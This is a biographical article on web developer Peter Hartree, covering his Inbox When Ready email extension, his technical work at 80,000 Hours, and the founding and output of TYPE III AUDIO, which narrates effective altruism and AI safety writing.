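# Peter Hartree's career, from 80,000 Hours to TYPE III AUDIO

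## Who is Peter Hartree, and what software did he build on his own?

Peter Hartree is a web developer and product builder who runs TYPE III AUDIO, a company that turns written work on effective altruism and AI safety into audio. Before that he worked twice for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, whose *Meet the team* page still lists him as an external advisor. He also builds software on his own. His product with the most users, Inbox When Ready, is a browser extension that hides a Gmail inbox until the user asks to see it.

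In *New podcast release Will MacAskill*, the philosopher Peter Singer describes effective altruism (EA) as a movement that asks how to use evidence and reason to do the most good. AI safety, meaning work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, has become one of its main causes. 80,000 Hours applies the same thinking to careers and is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. It grew out of a student society in Oxford, according to its co-founder Benjamin Todd, and now has over 50 staff and reaches 4 million people a year. 80,000 Hours' *Summary of our annual review May 2015* (2015) described the charity's job as advising talented graduates on the social impact of their careers. The charity has since narrowed its main focus, and its review of 2023 to mid-2025 gave top priority to the safe transition to artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of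 the intellectual work people do.

Hartree's working life in outline:

- 2014: 80,000 Hours hires him as a part-time remote web developer, according to 80,000 Hours' *Mid-year review September 2014* (2014).
- Summer 2015: he leaves the staff but keeps working for the charity as a freelancer, as 80,000 Hours (2016) reported.
- October 2015: he publishes Inbox When Ready.
- March 2017: he starts to earn money from a paid edition.
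- 2017 to 2021: he works at 80,000 Hours again, by the dates he gives on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where he writes as peterhartree.
- October 2022: TYPE III AUDIO starts up.

### Early years

Hartree gives the fullest account of how he got started in *I Used to Get Distracted by Email*, an autumn 2017 interview on Indie Hackers, a site for people who run small software businesses. He made his first website at 12 and worked as a freelance web developer in his teens. He then took a bachelor's degree in philosophy and spent a few years as a freelance contractor.

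Hartree's study of philosophy later influenced his software. As an undergraduate he read about the extended mind thesis, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers put forward in 1998. They argued that things outside the head can be fully part of a person's mind. *On tools and the extended mind* retells their example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who always carries a notebook and consults it before he goes anywhere. Because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people, Clark and Chalmers conclude that it is part of his cognitive system and not just a tool he uses.

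Hartree concluded from this that if a computer is an extension of the mind, the arrangement of its screens affects how well a person thinks, and a person can redesign it. He calls this "extended mind design" and considers it a useful frame for much of what other people call lifehacking or productivity advice. His conclusion doesn't really depend on whether a computer is part of the mind, since an inbox draws its owner's attention either way. Hartree told Indie Hackers that a key function of the extended mind is to help people allocate their attention, and that the everyday environment is hostile to this by default because so many parties gain from misdirecting that attention. So he began to observe where his own attention went during the day.

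### Hiding the inbox

One morning, while programming, Hartree opened Gmail to ask a client a question. New messages distracted him, and it was perhaps half an hour before he remembered the question. He thought Gmail would be far less disruptive if it didn't show the inbox at first.

The next day he wrote a Chrome extension, a small add-on that changes how the browser displays a page, to do that. He had been seeing his inbox 10 to 20 times a day, mostly without meaning to, and with the extension he saw it once or twice, on purpose. After a few weeks he put the extension on the Chrome Web Store, told a couple of friends and went back to his day job.

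The first version of Inbox When Ready did little more than hide the inbox. When it launched on Product Hunt, a site where makers announce new products, Hartree commented that users could still search their archive and write messages, and that a "Show Inbox" button brought the inbox back. An early store description recommended the software to people who like to handle email in batches and advised against it for anyone whose job requires very quick replies.

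He explained the reasoning behind the design in a later, undated Ness Labs interview, *Protect your focus with Peter Hartree, creator of Inbox When Ready*. Some years earlier, he had come across Stanford researcher BJ Fogg's behaviour model. As Hartree summarises it, the easiest way to change what people do is to work on triggers, which catch a person's attention, and ability, which is how easy the action is. People drink more water when there is a glass of it on their desk, because the glass is in view (the trigger) and within reach (the ability). Fogg's full model also includes motivation, but Hartree's account leaves it out, and the extension doesn't try to change users' motivation by persuading them to care less about email.

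Hartree used the model in reverse, to discourage a behaviour. He hid the inbox by default to remove a trigger, the accidental sight of new mail when someone opens Gmail for another purpose. This also lowers ability a little, since checking mail now takes a click, but he found that some users came to press "Show Inbox" automatically. For them he added a scheduled lockout, which disables the button during hours the user picks in advance and blocks the kinds of search that people use to get round it. The lockout works almost entirely by lowering ability, and it stops people who go looking for mail in order to procrastinate, which the hidden inbox alone doesn't do.

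Hartree told Ness Labs that about a third of users turn the lockout on. His own lockout runs from 4am to 11am, to protect the early hours when he works best. He writes his to-do list the day before, does three to five hours of concentrated work, and first checks email around lunch. More than half of users set up a way to hear about urgent messages immediately, often with Gmail's filters, which suggests that fear of missing something important is the main drawback of the approach. Hartree says people who worry about replying more slowly often find that their correspondents are happy with an answer within a day.

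In 2017 Hartree estimated that the extension gives people it suits an extra 30 to 60 minutes of focused work a week. In the Ness Labs interview he said that hundreds of users had reported saving at least an hour. These are users' own estimates, from people pleased enough to write in, so they are probably too high. In 2016 he tried to get firmer evidence by spending several days building a system for A/B tests, which give a feature to some users but not others and compare how often each group opens the inbox. He had too few users for most of the tests he wanted to run, and later called the investment somewhat premature.

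### From 25 users to 2,000

For the first half year he did almost nothing with the extension. He occasionally received thank-you notes, bug reports and requests, and in the spring of 2016 he noticed that it had about 25 weekly users and a few good reviews from strangers. That summer he set aside 10 days to find out whether many people might want it, and emailed or spoke on Skype with several dozen people who said they loved it. In early data, about 30% of those who tried the extension still used it two weeks later. That persuaded him to spend another 30 days on it in the autumn, three quarters of them on the product and the rest on finding users.

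He had thought of the product as a way to protect focus, but he learned from these conversations that many people had a worse problem, a bad overall routine for handling email. He began to experiment with features that would help them build a better one. The current extension, for example, lets users set a budget for how often and how long they look at their inbox, and tracks their use against it.

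He found most of his first 100 users by writing to people individually. He listed several hundred who might be interested: friends and colleagues, people who had posted about email productivity, and people who had complained in public about a rival extension that took a different approach. About 20% tried his extension, and he received no spam complaints. After the first hundred users, he turned to people with large audiences and won endorsements from the technology critic Tristan Harris and the journalist Ezra Klein, among others. He also credits this stage with a feature on Product Hunt, though Product Hunt's *Inbox When Ready* (2016) page dates the launch to 19 June 2016, when by his own figures he had fewer than 30 users. Either the feature came well after the listing, or his account slightly blurs the order of events.

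By the winter he had about 1,000 weekly users and had to decide how much more time to spend on the project. He first asked a few hundred of his most enthusiastic users for donations through Patreon, but knew within two weeks that donations would not sustain the work. He then settled on a free edition that adds a line advertising Inbox When Ready to the user's outgoing email, and a paid edition without that line for $36 a year.

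| Month | Weekly active users | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | 26 | none |
| September 2016 | 225 | none |
| November 2016 | 810 | none |
| February 2017 | 1,206 | none |
| April 2017 | 1,519 | $918 |
| June 2017 | 1,760 | $1,152 |
| August 2017 | 1,850 | $1,908 |
| September 2017 | 1,959 | $1,008 |
| October 2017 | 2,078 | month not complete |

The figures are the ones he gave Indie Hackers. Revenue from March to September 2017 was $7,580, equivalent to about 210 licences at full price, or roughly one for every ten weekly users. That is a decent rate for a small tool, but the revenue was a poor return on his time. He logged every hour he worked on the project, and by 1 October 2017 the total was 568.5, for an all-time wage of about $9 an hour. (Dividing the revenue by the hours gives about $13, so he presumably subtracted costs first.) He focused more on what each additional hour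 brought in, which had risen from about $50 to about $60 over three months.

His main regret was that he hadn't charged sooner. If he started again, he would ask for money soon after the first 100 users, because payment is strong evidence that people value a product and because paying users write more useful feedback. He also credited Y Combinator, the start-up programme he went through with 80,000 Hours in 2015, for advice such as launching before one feels ready. Like many people in effective altruism, he made rough numerical estimates of the costs and benefits of each task before choosing one, and he urged other developers to consider how their work could help with the world's most pressing problems.

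### The advertising signature

The line in the free edition bothered him. Around the time he designed the extension, he had become interested in attention design as a branch of interface design, partly through the philosopher Luciano Floridi's writing on infraethics. Floridi uses the word for background conditions, such as trust, shared expectations and the design of systems, that are not themselves right or wrong but make it easier or harder for people to act well. For example, there is nothing wrong with displaying a list of messages, but the way an email program displays them can make it harder for a billion people to concentrate on what they meant to do.

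By that standard, an advertisement at the foot of other people's email is awkward, and in 2017 Hartree called the signature "a moderately objectionable form of attention pollution", since it wins new users by interrupting people who never chose to install anything. He kept it because it let him give every feature to every user, and because it put the most pressure to pay on professionals, the group he felt comfortable asking for money. He also offered a free licence to anyone who couldn't pay, and hoped to find something better soon. Nearly nine years later, Hartreeworks' *Inbox When Ready for Gmail*, the store page of his own small company, still describes a free edition with the signature. The compromise evidently worked well enough commercially for him to keep it despite his discomfort, though his objection still applies.

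In 2017 he also set himself a target of 10,000 weekly users within a year, with only about three days a month to spend on the project. The Chrome store now shows 10,000 users and an average rating of 4.9 out of 5 from about 1,900 ratings, though this is years after his 2018 deadline and the store may count users differently than he did. He last updated the extension on 10 July 2026. Inbox When Ready is also available for Firefox and Microsoft Edge.

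His larger ambition was to influence the people who design Gmail itself, because their choices reach far more users than any extension could. By the time of the Ness Labs interview, he had settled for the smaller goal of influencing a specialist email program such as Superhuman, and had talked to several people about it without success. Users had also asked him for a version for Slack, the workplace chat program. He seriously considered it but gave up the idea because most people use Slack's own app, and outside developers can almost never modify such apps, which he called a major and underrated scandal.

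### Comment Helper for Google Docs

When he spoke to Ness Labs, he had just begun a second extension, for people who work on long shared documents with hundreds of comments. It lets them read comments from newest to oldest, search by word, person or date, and move between comments with the keyboard. According to Hartreeworks' *Comment Helper for Google Docs* page, someone who spends 20 hours a week in Google Docs and works 5% faster would save an hour a week. After a 30-day trial, the extension costs $30 a month, nearly as much as a year of Inbox When Ready, and Hartree suggests that employers might pay.

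The extension is still in public beta and has only 59 users, according to the store. It was last updated in February 2024, when TYPE III AUDIO was more than a year old.

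## What did he do at 80,000 Hours?

Hartree had a day job at 80,000 Hours for much of the time he worked on Inbox When Ready. He started there as a freelancer in June 2014 and joined the staff full-time in February 2015, according to 80,000 Hours' *Review of progress May 2015* (2015).

The charity was tiny, with about three interns at a time in 2013. Benjamin Todd, who ran it, spent much of that year on management. In 2014 he stopped taking interns and brought in a few freelancers instead, including a web developer. 80,000 Hours' *Review of program performance May 2015* (2015) reports that Hartree and a colleague named Ozzie together spent 26 weeks of 2014 on the website and other technical work, about a ninth of the total time people put into the charity that year. By May 2015 Hartree was one of four people on the core team.

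### The online guide

At the start of 2014 the charity's website was little more than a blog, with a one-page summary of its advice. It had taken down its old career guide in September 2013 and didn't publish a new one until September 2014, a gap Todd later listed among his mistakes. By April 2015 the new guide had 20 pages in four sections, plus 16 profiles of particular careers, and its pages received 46,000 unique views a month. Newsletter sign-ups had reached 313 a month, 20 times as many as in the same period a year earlier.

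Todd wrote much of the guide, and Hartree worked on the site that delivered it. Hartree's arrival also affected the charity's priorities. 80,000 Hours had planned to do more original research that year, including five in-depth career profiles, but didn't manage it, partly because it couldn't find a researcher to hire and partly because, with a web developer, it could make much faster progress on the website than expected.

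It is harder to tell how much of the growth came from the website itself. In the same months, the charity began using a grant of free Google advertising, published more blog posts, and benefited from a TEDx talk and an endorsement by the writer Cal Newport. The jump in newsletter sign-ups came partly from extra traffic and partly from a new appeal that slid down below the page header. The team showed it only to engaged readers because they worried about annoying people with a pop-up. The share of visitors who signed up rose from about 0.2% to over 1%. Todd later thought that a plain pop-up a year earlier would have brought in another 1,000 to 2,000 subscribers. 80,000 Hours didn't record who built the appeal, but Hartree is a likely candidate because the charity had so few technical people.

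The charity cared about page views and subscribers mainly because they led to what it called significant plan changes. It counted one when someone reported that 80,000 Hours had probably changed the career path they were going to follow. The number it attributed to online content rose from about 1.3 a month in early 2014 to 6.5 a month in early 2015. But over the same period, 80,000 Hours improved the request on its website for readers to report such changes in a survey, and responses rose from about 3 a month to about 12. Some of the apparent growth in impact may therefore be due to more people reporting their changes.

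### A questionnaire before the call

The charity also gave one-to-one careers advice, which it called coaching and which took about three hours per person in 2014. Staff kept asking the same questions, so they created a web tool where people could answer them in advance, and early in 2015 they rebuilt the service around it. Users first worked through the tool, then got advice by email or in a 30-minute Skype call. This removed one meeting per person and cut the total time to about an hour. The new online guide also saved time, since people could read the main ideas before the call.

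The head of coaching had been ill for much of 2014, and by the end of the year over 100 applicants were waiting. Under the new process, waits fell to less than a week. The charity coached 41 people in the first four months of 2015, compared with 28 in all of 2014. It also dropped competitive applications and let anyone buy coaching. At $60 and with no promotion, the service got more than one application a day.

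The shorter sessions don't seem to have made the advice worse. Of the 41 people coached in early 2015, 8 (20%) reported a significant plan change that the charity attributed mainly to coaching, compared with 3 out of 28 (11%) in 2014. The rate was higher in 2013, at 28%, but the charity spent over 20 hours on many of the people it coached that year. These numbers are small, and the questionnaire wasn't the only change, since Todd and his co-founder Will MacAskill did most of the coaching themselves in early 2015.

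80,000 Hours described Hartree as "responsible for much of our progress on the website and coaching process", which is clear but general credit from his employer. He presumably wrote at least some of the software for the questionnaire, but it is unclear whether he also chose the questions or planned the new workflow.

While working on the guide, the staff realised that they needed product design (working out what users need and shaping a product around it) about as much as they needed web development. None of them had a background in product design, so Hartree began to learn it. He used the skill a year later on his email extension, and he lists product management among his jobs at the charity.

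### Y Combinator and the first departure

In May 2015, Y Combinator admitted the charity, which had been rejected on an earlier application. Y Combinator is a start-up accelerator. It gives young companies money and advice for three months, and then they present to investors in Silicon Valley. It had begun accepting nonprofits about two years earlier, and Todd counts 80,000 Hours among the first to take part. The odds of getting a place were about 1 in 100. The charity also received a $100,000 donation, and the team spent June to September in the San Francisco Bay Area.

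By then 80,000 Hours had decided to grow fast. Its *Plans for the coming year May 2015* (2015) set a target of increasing significant plan changes from about 10 a month to 50 by October 2016. The charity considered hiring 10 coaches, but expected online content to be quicker and cheaper. It planned more career profiles, better articles and interactive tools such as a careers test. The plan depended heavily on web development, and the charity had one full-time web developer.

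Hartree told Indie Hackers that, besides the advice to launch early, he found two of the programme's maxims especially valuable: find people who love your product, and "you can always do less". He thought the programme's feedback mattered as much as its advice, because it trained people to follow that advice. He seems to have applied all this to his email extension, which he released that October.

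By then he had left the staff. 80,000 Hours reported a year later that he had "unexpectedly decided to leave" in summer 2015, but gave no reason. Since he says he went through Y Combinator with the charity, he probably left near the end of the programme or just after.

Hartree continued as a freelancer, which the charity said made the transition very easy, but it struggled to replace him. By the middle of 2016 it had found another freelance engineer, who also led the engineering of a translation platform at the online course company Coursera, but it still had no full-time engineer. His departure was one of several disruptions that kept the charity from hiring anyone from September 2015 to March 2016. MacAskill stopped working on 80,000 Hours that September to teach and to run its parent organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and an appointment to a senior position quickly fell through.

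80,000 Hours still grew quickly. In the year to May 2016, its plan changes, now weighted by expected impact, more than tripled, and the cost of each one fell from £730 to £354. Losing its only staff engineer evidently caused problems that the charity could work around, at least while that engineer was still on call.

80,000 Hours released two of its planned interactive tools in these same months. A career quiz came out in August 2015 and had over 350,000 page views by the following summer. A tool for making career decisions followed in September, and within a year it had almost 1,000 users a week and accounted for many of the charity's plan changes. Given his job and the dates, Hartree may well have built all or part of both tools, but 80,000 Hours didn't name the developers.

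### Return as technical lead

Hartree returned to 80,000 Hours in 2017 as technical lead. The charity's *Annual review December 2017* (2017) also calls him its lead engineer and says he was working close to full-time. He told Indie Hackers in autumn 2017 that he worked remotely, although the charity had by then moved its office to the Bay Area. It had seven full-time core staff besides Todd and spent about $767,000 that year, more than three times its 2014 budget.

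The charity now rated each plan change 0.1, 1 or 10, according to its size and expected impact. In 2016 the number rated 1 had more than quadrupled, mostly because of introductory articles and workshops, while the number rated 10 had risen by only 73%. So in 2017 the staff concentrated on "upgrading", which meant getting readers who already knew the basic ideas into a short list of priority careers, above all in technical AI safety research. They made the case for these careers in articles and podcasts, and invited readers to apply for coaching. The coaches selected about the top fifth of applicants, spoke to each of them for 30 to 60 minutes, and introduced them to people in the field.

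Hartree's job was to improve the systems and metrics for this process. The charity's figures for September 2017 give an idea of what he had to keep track of:

| Stage | September 2017 |
|---|---|
| Visitors to the website | 162,640 |
| Visitors who spent at least five minutes on a career review or problem profile | 3,042 |
| Applications for coaching | 225 |
| Applicants the charity most wanted to coach | 43 |
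| People coached | 41 |
| New plan changes rated 10 | 7 |

The table doesn't follow one group of people through every stage, since most of the seven plan changes came from coaching in earlier months. On average, about two years passed between someone's first use of the website and a plan change rated 10. The charity therefore had to follow the same people for years, rather than rely on monthly totals, to learn which articles or calls had worked.

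In 2017, 80,000 Hours rebuilt its user-data tracking. It combined records that it had kept separately, so staff could follow a person from the day they gave an email address, through their use of the site, to any change of plan. It also began recording coaching in its contacts database, including the hours spent on each person, to estimate how many plan changes an hour of coaching produced.

Another addition recorded how involved people already were in effective altruism when they joined the newsletter. This addressed a serious weakness in the charity's evidence. Many of the people it coached already had some connection to the movement and might have changed careers without its help. The charity asked 70 people who were active in effective altruism and had made a plan change rated 1 whether they had got involved because of 80,000 Hours. Of these, 32 said it had played no role, and only 13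 called it the main reason. A record made at sign-up is better evidence than an answer given years later, when people may not remember whether they found effective altruism or 80,000 Hours first.

All of this mattered more to 80,000 Hours than to most charities of its size, because it also used plan changes to raise money. It had explained in 2015 that it collected evidence of them and used that evidence to ask its community and former users for donations. In 2017 it raised almost $2 million, about half from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Staff also used the numbers to guide their own work, so a badly designed measure could misdirect them. They began 2017 aiming to triple the weighted total, but dropped that target around the middle of the year because the weights undervalued the biggest changes and many of the planned projects were better at producing small ones. 80,000 Hours thought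 more careful planning could have made it more effective for several months.

Better tracking could fix only part of the problem, though. A database can show that someone read an article in 2015 and took a job in 2017, but not what they would have done otherwise or how much good the job does. The charity estimated that donors would have had to give about $56 million extra to other good projects to achieve as much as all its plan changes to date. One person accounted for $20 million of this, but the charity's range for that person ran from $700,000 to $60 million, and better software would not have narrowed it much.

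Hartree probably led at least some of the work on the new tracking, since the charity made him responsible for systems and metrics. But the charity didn't say who built it, he returned partway through the year, and the charity also used freelancers. The year's main result was that the number of plan changes rated 10 rose from 19 to 50. This was due more to the coaches and writers, and to work done before he returned, than to Hartree.

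### A manager, then an advisor

The charity's technical plans for 2018 were to add ratings of 100 and 1,000 for the most valuable plan changes, revise the coaching application process again, and make the website more useful to the people it most wanted to coach. The new ratings were in use by the time of 80,000 Hours' *Annual Review* (2019), which covers 2018. The charity had also begun counting negative plan changes, where its advice had made someone's career worse, and recorded four that year.

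By then Hartree had some responsibility for the job board, a list of vacancies that the charity considered especially promising. Peter McIntyre, a colleague who worked on coaching, lists the board on his website, *Peter McIntyre and Biscuits*, among the programmes he set up. In 2017 the board listed about 10 jobs and had received over 70,000 views, but the charity knew of no clear case of anyone changing jobs because of it and didn't intend to invest more in it.

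A year later the charity had changed its mind and greatly improved the board, which now had 20,000 views a month and sent about 5,000 clicks a month to top vacancies. People had found jobs through it at Open Philanthropy and the AI company DeepMind, among other places. The charity wanted a full-time manager for the board, who would report to Hartree, and by April 2019 it had hired someone on a 12-month contract. In 2018 it had also appointed five team leads, probably including Hartree, to hire and manage everyone else. It is unknown how much of the improvement to the board was his own work.

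His last two years on the staff are much harder to reconstruct. On his EA Forum profile, peterhartree, he says he worked on web development, product management, strategy, internal systems and IT security, among other things. The list covers both his spells at the charity and gives no dates or projects. His work on the website, the data systems and the job board accounts for some of it, but his work on strategy and IT security is undocumented, as is how he divided his time between 2019 and 2021. He says he left in 2021 but doesn't say why.

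80,000 Hours still listed Hartree as one of its five external advisors in November 2026. It describes them as experts it consults in its research and decisions. The other four are researchers: the philosophers Toby Ord and Hilary Greaves, Greg Lewis, who works on biological risks, and Rohin Shah, who co-leads an AI alignment team at Google DeepMind. Hartree is the only one who made his career building products, so the charity may consult him on different matters. It doesn't specify what he advises on or when he began.

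## How did TYPE III AUDIO start, and what does it do?

TYPE III AUDIO grew out of Radio Bostrom, a podcast of papers by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on AI and the risk of human extinction. Hartree made it in the summer of 2022 with Perrin Walker, who narrated the papers, and Katy Moore, who checked the recordings. The company describes the podcast as a pilot on its *About us* page.

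Hartree announced Radio Bostrom on the EA Forum on 8 August 2022, with four papers recorded and about 20 planned. Bostrom had agreed to the recordings but had no formal role in the project. Three weeks later, the team released an audio introduction for people new to his work. One forum user questioned the choice of author, since critics of effective altruism were already using Bostrom's papers against it. The podcast had about 13,000 downloads in its first four months after a modest launch, according to TYPE III AUDIO's *Review of Q4* (2022). The team also raised $25,000 to promote it.

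### A quiet start

The company started in October 2022, though the exact date isn't public, with Hartree, Walker, Moore and an audio engineer, Jason Cotrebil. By the end of December it had the equivalent of about 4.5 full-time staff, all remote contractors. It had no real public launch, and in an early blog post, *Thanks for tuning in*, the team said it would keep a low profile until it had more to show. The company lists Hartree as "Founder & CEO" and doesn't name a co-founder.

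Its legal form is less certain. CorpSignals' *Type Iii Ltd* describes a small private company registered in England and Wales on 28 September 2022, whose activities include software and music publishing. The name and date fit, but they don't establish that it is Hartree's company.

In November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, and an FTX grant programme had supported Radio Bostrom. Hartree normally advised 80,000 Hours for 5 to 10 hours a month, but that November he spent more than 50 hours on the consequences of the collapse. He wrote that in the rush he had neglected a new hire at his own company, a mistake that cost £1,000 to £5,000.

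In March 2023, TYPE III AUDIO's *Seeking investment* asked investors for $1 million, but Hartree apparently didn't raise it that year. TYPE III AUDIO's *Year 1 review* (2023) lists only two sources of money: a $300,000 grant from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund and about $50,000 from clients. The company spent about $320,000, so its clients covered less than a sixth of its costs.

Most of the spending, about $290,000, went to 16 freelancers. Hartree took about $48,000, less than half what he had proposed in the grant application, because he wanted to put more into software. He also disclosed that he now owned the AI narration system and expected some future income from it, though probably not enough to change his effective hourly pay much.

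### How an article becomes audio

A client adds a few lines of code to its website to put an audio player on each page. According to TYPE III AUDIO's *Audio embed player*, the player looks up the page's address in the company's database when the page loads. If a narration exists, the player loads it. If not, the system creates one.

TYPE III AUDIO's software extracts an article's text and edits it for speech. Ordinary text-to-speech programs handle continuous prose well, but posts on AI safety and effective altruism are full of footnotes, acronyms, nested lists and tables. TYPE III AUDIO's *AI narration* compares the company's approach with that of the Nonlinear Library, an earlier project that made unofficial AI narrations of forum posts. Nonlinear's software read "2/3rds" as "two three R D S" and went straight from the end of an article into its footnotes without warning. TYPE III AUDIO's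 system announces headings and lists, usually replaces a slash with "or", and spells out acronyms unless its pronunciation database has a better pronunciation. The company chose these examples to sell its product, but mistakes like Nonlinear's make a long post hard to follow by ear.

Some of the editing removes material. The system replaces a table with a note that sends listeners to the original post, and it skips long web addresses and academic citations. In the 80,000 Hours feed, it now leaves out all footnotes and gives the number omitted in the episode description. A July 2025 article on the risks from power-seeking AI lost 84 footnotes. That is reasonable for someone listening on a walk, but a listener who wants to check the evidence has to go back to the written article.

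In the first version, the software then put the script into a Google Doc for a person to review. People are unlikely to have kept reviewing every script once the company was narrating more than 500 posts a month. A synthetic voice reads the finished script, and the system also releases the narration as a podcast episode if the article meets the client's conditions. On the EA Forum, posts with more than 30 karma, a score based on readers' votes, go into one feed, and those with more than 125 go into a smaller feed of popular posts.

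The player also records when people start listening and how far they get, which helps TYPE III AUDIO estimate total listening time and report it to clients. The company says it collects no personally identifiable information.

Human narration took far more work. The company cited an industry norm of three to six hours of reading and editing for each finished hour. For one 20-minute article, TYPE III AUDIO (2022) logged half an hour of quality assurance in production notes left in its public feed of early episodes. The team also offered editing to people who recorded themselves. They could read in a single take and clap whenever they made a mistake, presumably to help an editor find it quickly.

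### From selected posts to every post

The company's early clients included 80,000 Hours, the EA Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site on reasoning and AI where much AI safety writing appears. The company set up and ran a podcast for the EA Forum. Hartree launched it on 5 December 2022 in a post called *Announcing*. Two volunteers, Garrett Baker and David Reinstein, had started a similar podcast in July 2021 but hadn't released a narration since January 2022. Reinstein welcomed the new podcast and offered to merge the old recordings into it.

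The first episodes had human narrators and included several winners of a contest for criticism of effective altruism. Some listeners wanted human narration to continue. When one of them asked how to find only the human narrations, the forum's team replied that it planned to move entirely to AI unless users strongly preferred human narrators. With AI, it could narrate every post for the price of a few professional readings a week. Human readings were also hard to schedule because most discussion of a post took place within days of publication. The listener answered that most posts aren't urgent, that people benefit from listening even if they never comment, and that volunteers were willing to read for free. Those are fair points about quality, but they don't show how to cover hundreds of posts a month.

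AI narration of all new EA Forum posts began as a pilot on 30 May 2023. In *Announcement*, peterhartree, Walker and colleagues (2023) said they expected the pilot to last a few weeks, called it "Nonlinear Library 2.0" and thanked the Nonlinear team for its advice. A listener soon pointed out that episode titles didn't give the author's name, which the team called a strange oversight and fixed. Another asked about alt text, the written descriptions that authors attach to images. In the comments on the May *Announcement*, the team admitted that it had written code to read alt text aloud but had forgotten to release it.

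The next project used human narration again. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, wanted audio versions of its readings, and Walker recorded about 80 of them for the AI Safety Fundamentals courses on alignment and governance. On 9 June, peterhartree, Jamie B and colleagues (2023) released most of the core readings in *Announcement*. Within hours a user reported broken and misdirected links, and Hartree fixed them that night. People listened to the recordings for a total of about 2,000 hours in three months, far more than the team expected. Hartree guessed that these were the company's most valuable narrations per hour of listening. During that period, 350 people took the governance course, including 60 mid-career policy staff from the US, the UK and the EU.

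In July, LessWrong got AI narration for all new posts. The LessWrong *Announcement* (2023) said the system would handle specialist terms gracefully, but one listener noticed that the announcement's own narration mispronounced LaTeX, the software for typesetting mathematics. Another listener heard the voice announce the end of a list where there was no list, and also pointed out that the audio might stay the same after an author rewrote or retracted a post. The team could make a new narration on request and was working on a way to detect significant changes automatically.

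In August the EA Forum added narrations of posts from its archive with more than 100 karma. In *Announcement*, peterhartree, Walker and colleagues (2023) said the AI narration feature was popular, with about 400 hours of listening in June and 300 in July. The forum also stopped paying for human narration of curated posts, which its staff pick as especially good. Human narration cost $500 per hour of finished audio, and the team's data suggested that listeners completed AI narrations at a similar rate.

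A forum user asked whether the team had copyright permission for the old posts. Sharang Phadke, who worked on the forum, confirmed that it didn't and said he would email the people whose posts they planned to narrate, if the posts dated from before the forum changed its licence. The forum had announced the feature 11 days earlier, before settling the question.

Hartree's company also turned email newsletters into podcasts. Posting on the forum as peterhartree, he listed four: Zvi Mowshowitz's blog newsletter, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Jeffrey Ding's *ChinAI*, and the Future of Life Institute's newsletter on the EU AI Act. He thought that many good newsletters went unread and that audio was one way to get their contents to busy people.

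### Choosing a voice

The most persistent complaint was that the voice sounded robotic. TYPE III AUDIO used Microsoft's Azure speech service, which cost about $1 per hour of narration. In July 2023 the team explained that ElevenLabs, which many listeners thought sounded more natural, cost about $10 per hour. For the roughly 500 hours of AI narration the company made in its first year, the difference was about $4,500. That is small compared with a budget of $320,000, so price probably wasn't the only reason for using Azure, although the difference would grow with the number of posts.

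When a forum user complained that the narrations lagged behind the latest technology, Hartree replied that besides cost, he cared about speed, reliability and fine-grained control. Control matters because so much of the system consists of small corrections to how the voice reads things. He was surprised that no much better option had appeared, expected one later in 2024, and said the company would switch when it arrived.

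In the comments on the May 2023 announcement, the team also asked listeners whether they would prefer a female narrator. Listeners suggested adding a British woman's voice to the comparison, or letting each author choose. The team had considered rotating between several voices, but each Azure voice behaved somewhat differently, so using more than one would require more checking. The British female voices it tried were too buggy to use. It also suspected, based only on anecdotes, that people understand a familiar voice better and can play it faster.

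By December 2024 the company had three new voices it considered about equally good, and Hartree asked listeners to vote. According to *LessWrong audio help us choose the new voice* (2024), the team had reviewed services from ElevenLabs, Amazon, OpenAI and others for performance, reliability, customisation and price. In the vote, the existing voice, Ryan, and a new one called Echo tied for a slight lead that wasn't statistically significant.

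The company kept the Ryan voice because regular listeners were used to it, and because a user's question had led Hartree to evidence that less expressive voices are easier to understand at high speed. That is a sensible criterion for people who play long posts at double speed, though it favours the keenest listeners over newcomers who might prefer a warmer voice. Hartree recalled in *EA Forum audio help us choose the new voice* (2024) that human narrators had also divided listeners, with the same narrators drawing "love letters" and "hate mail" in surprisingly similar proportions.

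Other complaints were easier to deal with. One listener's podcast app couldn't handle emoji in file names, which caused trouble because some EA Forum users put a small orange diamond in their usernames. Hartree had the diamonds filtered out, left other emoji in the narrations, and apologised for not seeing the message sooner.

### The first-year target

The company missed its original targets by a wide margin.

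| | Aim at launch | Aim at the end of 2022 | Output by October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human narration | more than 500 hours | 500 hours | 119 hours |
| AI narration | thousands of hours | at least 1,000 hours | about 500 hours |

Hartree first reported 140 hours of human narration, then corrected the figure to 119 the next day. The public feed of early episodes contains 167 episodes, about 90 hours of mostly human narration, and ends in June 2023, so 119 hours by October is plausible.

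The shortfall matters less than it seems, because the team decided during the year that the hard part was getting people to listen, not making narrations. The review estimated total listening at about 26,000 hours, with about 55% from 80,000 Hours and 20% from LessWrong. Hartree's former employer, 80,000 Hours, had a popular website and podcast, and its new career guide alone gave Walker's recordings a large audience.

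AI narration made up about four fifths of the audio but only about a tenth of the listening. That works out to nearly 200 hours of listening for each hour of human narration, and about five for each hour of AI narration. The comparison favors human narration, because the AI service started eight months later and narrated every new post rather than a selection.

These are also estimates. The company first estimated that people listened for more than 10,000 hours in its first quarter, assuming they finished half of the episodes they downloaded. It later lowered the estimate to more than 5,000 hours.

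Hartree judged the year by cost per hour of listening, which was about $12 if the software was counted as worth nothing. He thought many projects in effective altruism would pay $1 to $10 for an extra hour of people's attention, and $10 to $20 for the most valuable material. By that standard, the first year was worth the money only if much of the audio belonged in the higher range or if people kept listening. He forecast another 28,000 hours of listening by October 2024, which would have lowered the cost per hour to about $6, but the company hasn't published the actual figures.

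### Clients and output since 2023

In October 2023 Hartree planned to wind down human narration, with Walker continuing independently. In April 2024 LessWrong's curated podcast still had new episodes labelled as human voice, with a request for listeners to support them through Patreon.

He was less sure about the TYPE III Library, a website meant to help people find the best thing to listen to next. He had once considered it the company's long-term future, but after several user tests he saw no strong evidence that people wanted it. The company's home page no longer mentions it. Hartree cut his time on TYPE III AUDIO to a fifth for the rest of 2023 and planned to decide that winter whether it would be his main job in 2024. He doesn't seem to have published the decision, but his forum profile still lists the company as his current work.

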